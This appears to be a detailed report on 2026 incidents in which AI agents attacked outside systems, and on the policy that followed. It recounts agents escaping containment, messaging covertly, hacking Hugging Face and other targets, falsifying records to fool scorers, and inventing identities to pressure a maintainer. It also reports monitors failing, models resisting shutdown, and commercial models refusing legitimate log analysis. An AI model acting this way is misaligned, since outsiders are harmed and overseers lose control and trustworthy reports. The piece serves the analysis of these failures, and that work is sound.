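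Before these incidents, officials had mostly worried about people misusing models. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed cases in which agents attacked outsiders without anyone intending it. The June order's review is tied to a planned release, so it offered little help with this danger. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

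### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks. In each one, an agent had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do so that it could choose suitable safeguards before releasing them. It therefore turned off the filters that normally block dangerous work and used versions that refused less. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the test also lacked two protections: an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions, and monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

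The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. They got past these limits by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service on OpenAI's network, and they also used the service to leave messages for one another.

Once online, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them together with flaws in the company's software. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that the agents had also got into four accounts at other online services.

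Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. GPT-5.6 agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. According to The Decoder, it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were involved. When Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Security researchers had already been complaining about such refusals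 for months.

OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, the day its agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. The company responded quickly once it understood what had happened, but its staff had missed several earlier signs. In late May a team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the internal service they were using to communicate. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

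The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about who is liable for such a break-in and how soon a developer must disclose it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Intent matters legally, and a prosecutor would struggle to find a person who intended the break-in.

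### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend a total of six days at its offices. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

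OpenAI had first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but the outside researchers concluded that they did so mainly for clues about how to fool the test's automatic scorer. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the intended flaws, but they had read about ExploitGym online and expected its scorer to check their method. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

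Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The agents' written reasoning strongly suggests that they did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the exercise. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO". Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that used the message board during the attack soon took part. Some refused because they judged the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

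Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. In those cases, the agents reasoned only about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people, but a false record can also mislead a human investigator.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This left out the later attack on OpenAI's own network and most of the weeks in which staff missed the warning signs. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the researchers' report. The researchers took no payment and said that, apart from the cuts they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

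### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during routine hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As usual in such tests, Anthropic had turned off the model's cyber safeguards.

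| Model | What it did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software | 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
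| An unreleased research model | Broke into accounts unrelated to the test | It stopped when it recognised that the systems were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No worse than the others, in Anthropic's preliminary view |

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 old test records. That search missed some records, and the company found the fourth incident only in August, while gathering files for METR. The incident happened in January, and the public learned of it about eight months later. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It notified everyone affected and agreed to let METR investigate independently.

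Meta disclosed a similar incident on 6 August, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed one on 7 August, according to the newsletter writer Jurgen Gravestein. Scientific American reported that in Meta's case, a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

The Record wrote in August that the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic had "rattled policymakers". American officials could point to little published policy in response, because the White House was keeping its review framework secret.

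### Claude Mythos 5 and the British test

In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute was comparing how well seven models could attack two simulated networks. It turned off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents could therefore reach outside systems without escaping the test environment.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents targeted real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 Mythos 5 runs, and one was among the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent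 malicious files to real people and left notes offering to work with other agents. Agents in later runs found and used these notes.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the attack had narrowly failed because of human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

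The agents' activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. The institute told GitHub and others affected, and published its report on 4 August.

The institute, a government body, was investigating its own mistake. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended limits. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely.

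In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American tests were complete. The official who explained the request did not mention the July incident.

### The replay experiments

In both the British test and Anthropic's own, Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. If it really treated its targets as imaginary, the attacks look more like a misunderstanding. A transcript can't show whether it did, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. Researchers can learn more by replaying the situation with one detail changed and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

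Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), using simulated copies of the original test. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The institute explained in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that telling the model the target was a real, unconnected person did not lower the rate of attacks. The rate should have fallen if a sincere mistake about the target had been the main cause. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

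Anthropic ran comparable experiments on the PyPI incident. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the recorded run and edited the evidence available to it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it was not in the middle of the task.

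These results led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified its actions.

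Anthropic published a further assessment on 23 October, the same day as the institute's study. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered the nine British runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

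Newer models did better. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, where the task could not be solved within the stated limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident, the newer models still took harmful actions, but only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

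The institute likewise found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two organisations disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. If awareness explained it, the improvement might disappear on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

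### Agents on government websites

The next disclosures involved agents that already had permission to use the web. In early September, independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective reported that agents, apparently built by OpenAI, had been secretly posting messages on an obscure German wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described traces of the agents on other sites. The agents had used other people's exposed access keys to download crime statistics from an FBI site, made nearly 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, and exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

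These agents seem to have been answering research questions rather than taking a hacking test. The FBI statistics were already public, and the keys only let the agents get around restrictions on automated downloads. But OpenAI had not disclosed any of this activity, and some experts called for rules that would force companies to disclose it.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that an internal review had found its agents interacting with American government websites in "unexpected ways". They included two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and one tied to Census Bureau data, according to *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites* (Ruskin, 2026). *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agents had also tried to hack an Education Department website. *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites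 of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (Education Week, 2026) identified the target as the department's office for civil rights.

Five days later, outside researchers published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), using evidence from two web archives and scanning services. They called the attempt on the Education Department rudimentary and found a similar one against Canada's national library and archives. Both attempts failed. Agents had also probed sites run by the White House, the Pentagon, the Justice Department and several states, using aggressive methods that stopped short of hacking but sometimes broke the sites' rules. The researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information.

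The direct harm therefore appears to have been small, but OpenAI was slow to disclose it. Some of the related activity Nolan described began in May, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about the government sites until outsiders had been reporting on its agents for weeks.

DiMolfetta noted that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems. The disclosure gave current officials an example involving their own websites. In October, federal agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued voluntary guidance on containment. The incidents also prompted bills in Congress.

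### Bad aims, eagerness or poor security?

The incidents differed in how the agents reached outsiders and who noticed.

| Incident | How agents reached outsiders | How people found out | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | They broke through containment | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | 16 July, and 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four tests | A mistake left the internet connected | Anthropic searched old records | 30 July, and 9 September for the fourth |
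| The British test | Testers allowed internet access | The institute's security staff saw unusual traffic | 4 August |
| Government websites | The agents apparently had permission to use the web | OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity | 25 September |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. Better test security could have prevented nearly all the damage. Anthropic thought its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended, and OpenAI calculated that its existing chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But monitoring only helps if staff act on the alerts, and OpenAI's staff had let a suspicious run continue in June.

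Poor security let the agents reach outsiders, but it does not explain why they attacked them. In the British test every agent had internet access, yet in most runs the agents stayed within the limits. Mythos 5 broke the limits in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. These figures are rough because some agents reused accounts and instructions left by earlier ones, so the runs were not independent. Anthropic's later comparison of its own models gives firmer evidence that some are more likely than others to do harm in the same situation.

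There is a lot of evidence that the agents attacked because they pursued their tasks too eagerly. The Hugging Face attack grew out of tasks that agents could not solve, and some of the British agents had misleading instructions. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised an attack. But eagerness doesn't explain everything. The British institute saw attacks even when the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI thought this cooperation probably came from training in which agents were meant to work together. It also found that cheating and unauthorised messages had both increased during training that contributed to its prototype.

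Models with harmful aims of their own might be expected to pursue something unrelated to the test, such as copying their weights to another computer or hiding from their developers. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents. The closest thing to such evidence is that agents falsified records at OpenAI, and edited posts and invented people in the British test, but in both cases they were still trying to pass.

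*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that people who described the attack as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue were missing the point. The evidence partly supports this, because a model can be dangerous without having a secret plan. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it could say that real people would be hurt, so it gave too little weight to harming them, whatever it was trying to achieve. Securing every test environment would not fix that fault in the model.

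### Would ordinary security controls be enough?

Several security specialists thought alarm about the incidents had gone too far. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who said people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He took the hacks seriously but saw no good argument for concluding from them that AI would control everything and kill everyone. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said companies could monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect abnormal behaviour, as they already do with other security risks.

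Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, said that people could not unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that Anthropic's most capable models need specialised machines that exist essentially only in data centres. Amodei had warned in an essay that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would work, survive or escape the police.

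The incidents support the specialists on these points. The agents did not copy themselves to outside machines, and Hugging Face removed them within days using ordinary measures such as closing the flaws, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. OpenAI also found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

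But an agent can do serious damage without copying itself anywhere. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while their models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so Tait's objection doesn't apply to that kind of attack. OpenAI had tested its containment beforehand, but the agents got through by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A developer can add more layers of protection, but the model it is trying to contain is especially good at finding such flaws.

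Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its three main incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

Controls are also harder to design when an agent has legitimate work online. A hacking test can run on a network with no outside connection, but an agent that collects public statistics needs the web, and the developer has to decide which of thousands of ordinary-looking requests go too far. Hartman accepted that controls would mean losing some capability and speed. OpenAI took on part of that loss in August, when it paused some of its training to strengthen security.

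The specialists Johnson interviewed also criticised the lack of federal oversight and truly independent review. Most of the evidence about these incidents came from the organisations responsible for them, and no federal agency had published its own investigation by mid-September, when Johnson's article appeared.

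## Finding flaws faster than they can be fixed: July to November 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic investigated attacks that nobody had ordered, people kept using their models to find software flaws, and maintainers could not keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for 629 of them, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

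### From discovery to installation

A flaw that a model finds goes through five stages before users are safe from it:

1. Discovery. The model reports a crash or a suspected flaw, which Anthropic calls a candidate.
2. Confirmation. A person reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do this.
3. Private disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer and keeps the details secret, usually for 90 days or until a patch is out.
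4. Patching. The maintainer writes, tests and releases a fix.
5. Installation. Users install the fix. If a manufacturer has built the software into a camera or a router, it first has to issue an update of its own.

The last stage is a race to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the maintainer changed. With AI, hackers can turn a newly discovered flaw into an exploit within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, the security firm Mandiant said that exploits were already appearing an average of seven days before patches.

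Anthropic's figures show where the flaws pile up. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and a copy of the dashboard's text that Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, published at the time.

| Flaws of every severity | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
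| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The first backlog is of candidates waiting to be confirmed. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. That left roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had examined. Most are probably real, since the firms confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed, but Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so the rest may be less reliable. Sending reports directly gets them to maintainers sooner, but the maintainers then have to identify the false ones themselves.

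The second backlog is in patching. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, about 71 percent, so in most cases they knew about the flaw but had not yet fixed it. Between May and November, they received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and released about three patches a day. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched tripled.

Recent reports can't explain most of the backlog, although many of the unpatched reports were recent and maintainers had had little time to act on those sent in late October. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. The true number may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since found that many of its reports were duplicates. It stopped counting these in November, according to its *About this dashboard*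 (2026). The company may also have missed some patches.

The work is spread unevenly across projects. By November, Anthropic had made public more than ten flaws in wolfSSL alone, the encryption library in which Mythos Preview had found a way to forge certificates. The dashboard covers only Anthropic's findings, but maintainers also receive reports from OpenAI's users, independent researchers and anyone else with a capable model.

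### How a backlog grows

Suppose the volunteers who maintain a small project can patch 10 flaws a week. They used to get 8 reports a week. Now they get 30, all valid, so the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 240 after 12 weeks. If they patch flaws in the order reported, one reported at that point will wait 24 weeks. From about the seventh week on, new reports wait longer than the usual 90-day disclosure deadline, so a finder who keeps to that deadline could publish the details before a patch exists.

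If an AI tool let the volunteers patch twice as fast, they would fix 20 flaws a week, and the backlog would still grow by 10. Sorting the reports can improve safety more. If only 3 of the 30 flaws reported each week are dangerous and the volunteers take those first, they can fix them without delay, even at the old pace of 10 a week. The backlog grows just as fast but consists of minor flaws. But somebody has to read all 30 reports to find the 3 dangerous ones.

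### The government's clearinghouse

In June, President Trump had ordered a clearinghouse that was meant to take over some of this sorting. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The law firm Steptoe listed its members under the June order as the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the directors of the NSA and CISA. Officials said open-source groups and infrastructure companies were taking part but did not name any. Anthropic has said it will participate.

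Anyone can report a vulnerability to Gold Eagle through VINCE, an online system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute runs the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and software makers for decades. VINCE uses automation and AI to analyse and rank the reports, and the centre's staff then decide which ones to take up with the software's makers. Gold Eagle is also supposed to coordinate scanning so that companies don't all search the same program and overlook others. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that Gold Eagle has no power to make a company fix anything.

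The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had "already begun" to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but did not say how many. A month later, a CISA fact sheet described the system in general terms. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, urged the government to start measuring how long patches take. She told Cybersecurity Dive that otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

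Experts disagreed about which of Gold Eagle's tasks were worth doing. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was already a bit outdated, because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He saw more value in the government telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Unlike volunteer maintainers, officials know which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that finding flaws "was never the bottleneck" and that validating and fixing them was still largely human work.

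Anthropic's figures support parts of both views. Few of its candidate flaws turn out to be false, as Lorenc would expect. But people still have to check them, and Anthropic says this step limits how many it can report. A well-staffed clearinghouse could therefore speed up confirmation. It would do less for the 4,458 flaws that maintainers already know about, unless it also helps them write patches.

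It is doubtful that Gold Eagle has enough staff. The White House said it would use "existing authorities and resources", and Moussouris thought the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could sit for weeks or months. She also objected to the Treasury leading the programme, because the department had no experience of this work and no relationships with researchers. Big banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains why the Treasury was chosen. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, said that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given the job, and that the private sector was doing well without a new body.

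Private companies had set up three similar schemes that summer. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells fixes. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, had argued in June that this kind of decentralised disclosure works better than a state-run clearinghouse. But parallel schemes can send a maintainer the same report several times, and neither these schemes nor Gold Eagle can stop outside researchers from scanning whatever they like.

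Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. They rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to protect them from lawsuits when they share information about vulnerabilities, but in February Congress had extended the act only to the end of September. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that the administration wanted to extend it for ten more years.

### Is one list of unpatched flaws too dangerous?

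The most serious objection to Gold Eagle is that an attacker who broke into its database, VINCE, could learn about real, unfixed flaws in hundreds of products, ranked by importance. "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" Moussouris wrote. She noted that someone at CISA, one of the agencies behind Gold Eagle, had left keys to the agency's cloud systems in a public code repository for six months. When the White House launched the clearinghouse, it did not explain how it would protect the data.

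Such lists already exist, however. Anthropic holds the details of thousands of unpatched flaws, and the CERT Coordination Center was handling private reports long before July. Most people will keep reporting flaws to the software's makers first, as Lorenc expected, so Gold Eagle will see only some of them. But those are likely to be the ones that matter most to the country, which would make the smaller list more valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

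The damage from a theft would depend on how long each flaw stays on the list. If maintainers patched within two weeks and users installed the patches promptly, much of a stolen copy would soon be useless. At the pace shown on Anthropic's dashboard, a thief would have months to use it. The clearinghouse would be safer if it passed reports on quickly and kept as little detail as possible, but it has little control over the slow repairs.

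### Deadlines for federal agencies

Binding Operational Directive 26-04, CISA's main order to civilian agencies after the June order, covers the final stage, installation. It requires agencies to sort flaws as in the example above and to fix the most dangerous ones within three days. Four questions determine a flaw's urgency, and CISA publishes the answers to three of them, so an agency mainly has to know which of its own systems face the internet (CISA, *BOD 26-04*, 2026).

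Moussouris objected that two or three of the four criteria depend on the organisation, and that no central body can set one order of repairs for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Her count looks high, since CISA supplies many of the answers. But she is right that the questions leave out what a system is for, so a server that holds cafeteria menus and one that holds medical records can get identical answers.

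The directive also depends on the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE), because CISA's answers are attached to its entries. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI tools are flooding the catalogue with new flaws and sharply reducing the quality of its data. If an entry is wrong or missing, an agency may fix flaws in the wrong order. The directive does nothing about flaws that are still secret or have no patch.

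The directive doesn't cover national security systems or certain systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. CISA's acting director encouraged everyone else, including private companies, to adopt similar practices, but CISA can't require them to. Civilian agencies have until 7 December to meet the new deadlines, so it is too early to tell whether they patch faster.

### What the companies asked for in return

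AI developers and security firms put pressure on the government too. On 27 August OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". More than 100 companies backed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories include banks, the carmaker General Motors and Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents had broken into seven weeks earlier. OpenAI had published its full technical report on that attack the day before the letter.

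The letter asked governments to:

- pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money;
- share intelligence about threats and coordinate the response to attacks;
- speed up the expansion of trusted access programmes, especially for the suppliers of critical infrastructure;
- give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI, along with practical help; and
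- impose costs on attackers.

The signatories' most pointed request was for more defenders to get new models sooner, after officials had spent the summer limiting who got them first. They did not ask for testing before release, security rules for developers or any other legal duty on the companies that signed the letter.

It also asked AI companies to provide "significant funding" and training but, as TechInformed observed, set no deadlines, binding requirements or investment amounts. Many of the signatories sell security products or AI models, so they would profit if governments and businesses followed their advice, though security specialists recommend most of it anyway, such as fixing the worst flaws first and limiting what each account can do. OpenAI separately committed the $1 billion in subsidised access and support for defenders. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says this includes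 a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments with security.

OpenAI asked for much more on 21 October, when it published the policy blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The blueprint called on governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, services that host and run models, organisations that offer AI products to the public, and users. It also called on governments to invest in cyber defence, deal with old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance, and strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. OpenAI cited its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reason for stricter standards across the industry.

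The proposal went further than the White House, which still described its arrangements with developers as voluntary. Binding duties of this kind would need a statute. They would also apply to some of OpenAI's competitors, including services that host open-weight models. The developers of those models can't supervise how people use them, but a hosting service can check its customers and watch for attacks, which is a good security reason to include it. However, developers such as OpenAI now bear some of the responsibility for misuse, and the proposal would spread that responsibility over many other companies and their customers.

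### The outages of November

Between 11 and 17 November, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. After months of warnings about AI-enabled attacks, many people wondered whether one had begun.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that the failures were connected, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. Large systems regularly fail for ordinary reasons, and five failures in a week can be a coincidence.

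The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. By that account, the agency's own repairs caused the failure, not an attacker or a misbehaving agent. No such explanation is on record for the other outages, so they are not evidence that hurried patching is bringing down systems across the economy.

The NSA case still shows that patching carries a risk, because a patch changes a working program and sometimes breaks something else. If one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, an organisation that installs 100 patches a month can expect an outage about every ten months. One that installs 1,000 can expect one a month, and probably more if its staff have less time to test each patch. CISA's three-day deadline probably wasn't the cause at the NSA, since the directive exempts national security systems, but civilian agencies face the same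 risk when they hurry.

Slowing down is also risky, because each day of testing gives attackers another day to use the flaw. The best compromise is to rush only the few most important patches and test the rest properly. The August letter also suggested finding other ways to protect essential systems that can't be patched without disruption. For example, a hospital might disconnect an old scanner from the internet until its manufacturer has tested the fix.

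### When there is no single program to patch

In early November Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption that some systems still use. Its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found both within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026).

An RSA key relies on a large public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who works out the primes can read messages meant for the key's owner or forge the owner's digital signature. In 1024-bit RSA, the public number is 1,024 binary digits long. One of the weaknesses lets an attacker get past older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring, or finding the primes, for keys in bulk.

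Most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are programming mistakes that the affected program's maintainer can correct. Bulk factoring exploits short keys, so a program can follow the RSA standard and still be exposed. To remove this weakness, every organisation that uses such keys has to find them, issue longer ones and make sure everyone who relies on the old keys accepts the new ones. Some older devices can't use longer keys, so their owners will have to replace them.

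## Bills, a signed accord and a federal investigation: September to December 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary shut down a frontier model. By September, Congress had almost no time left to pass either before the midterm elections. At the end of that month, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the September accord, a voluntary statement on internal controls and audits. By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under a 1914 statute that, unlike the accord, lets officials demand answers.

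### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop their most powerful models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order them to do so. Lieu's published copy is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had a draft before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

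The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if developing that system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. A switch would have little effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

The Secretary could issue an order only after finding that one of these things had happened outside testing:

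- A model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

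The response would have to be proportionate. For instance, officials could order a company to cut off certain accounts without restricting other users. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials could inspect its premises to check. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. Breaking the bill's other rules, such as the duty to report an incident within 15 days, could cost up to $2 million a day.

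Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* questioned whether a switch would always work, because models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. The first item on the bill's list, a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, raises the same problem. A second instruction from Washington would help only if the company had another way to stop the model, such as cutting the power to its servers. The bill leaves the technical standards for shutdown voluntary.

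### The FRONTIER Act

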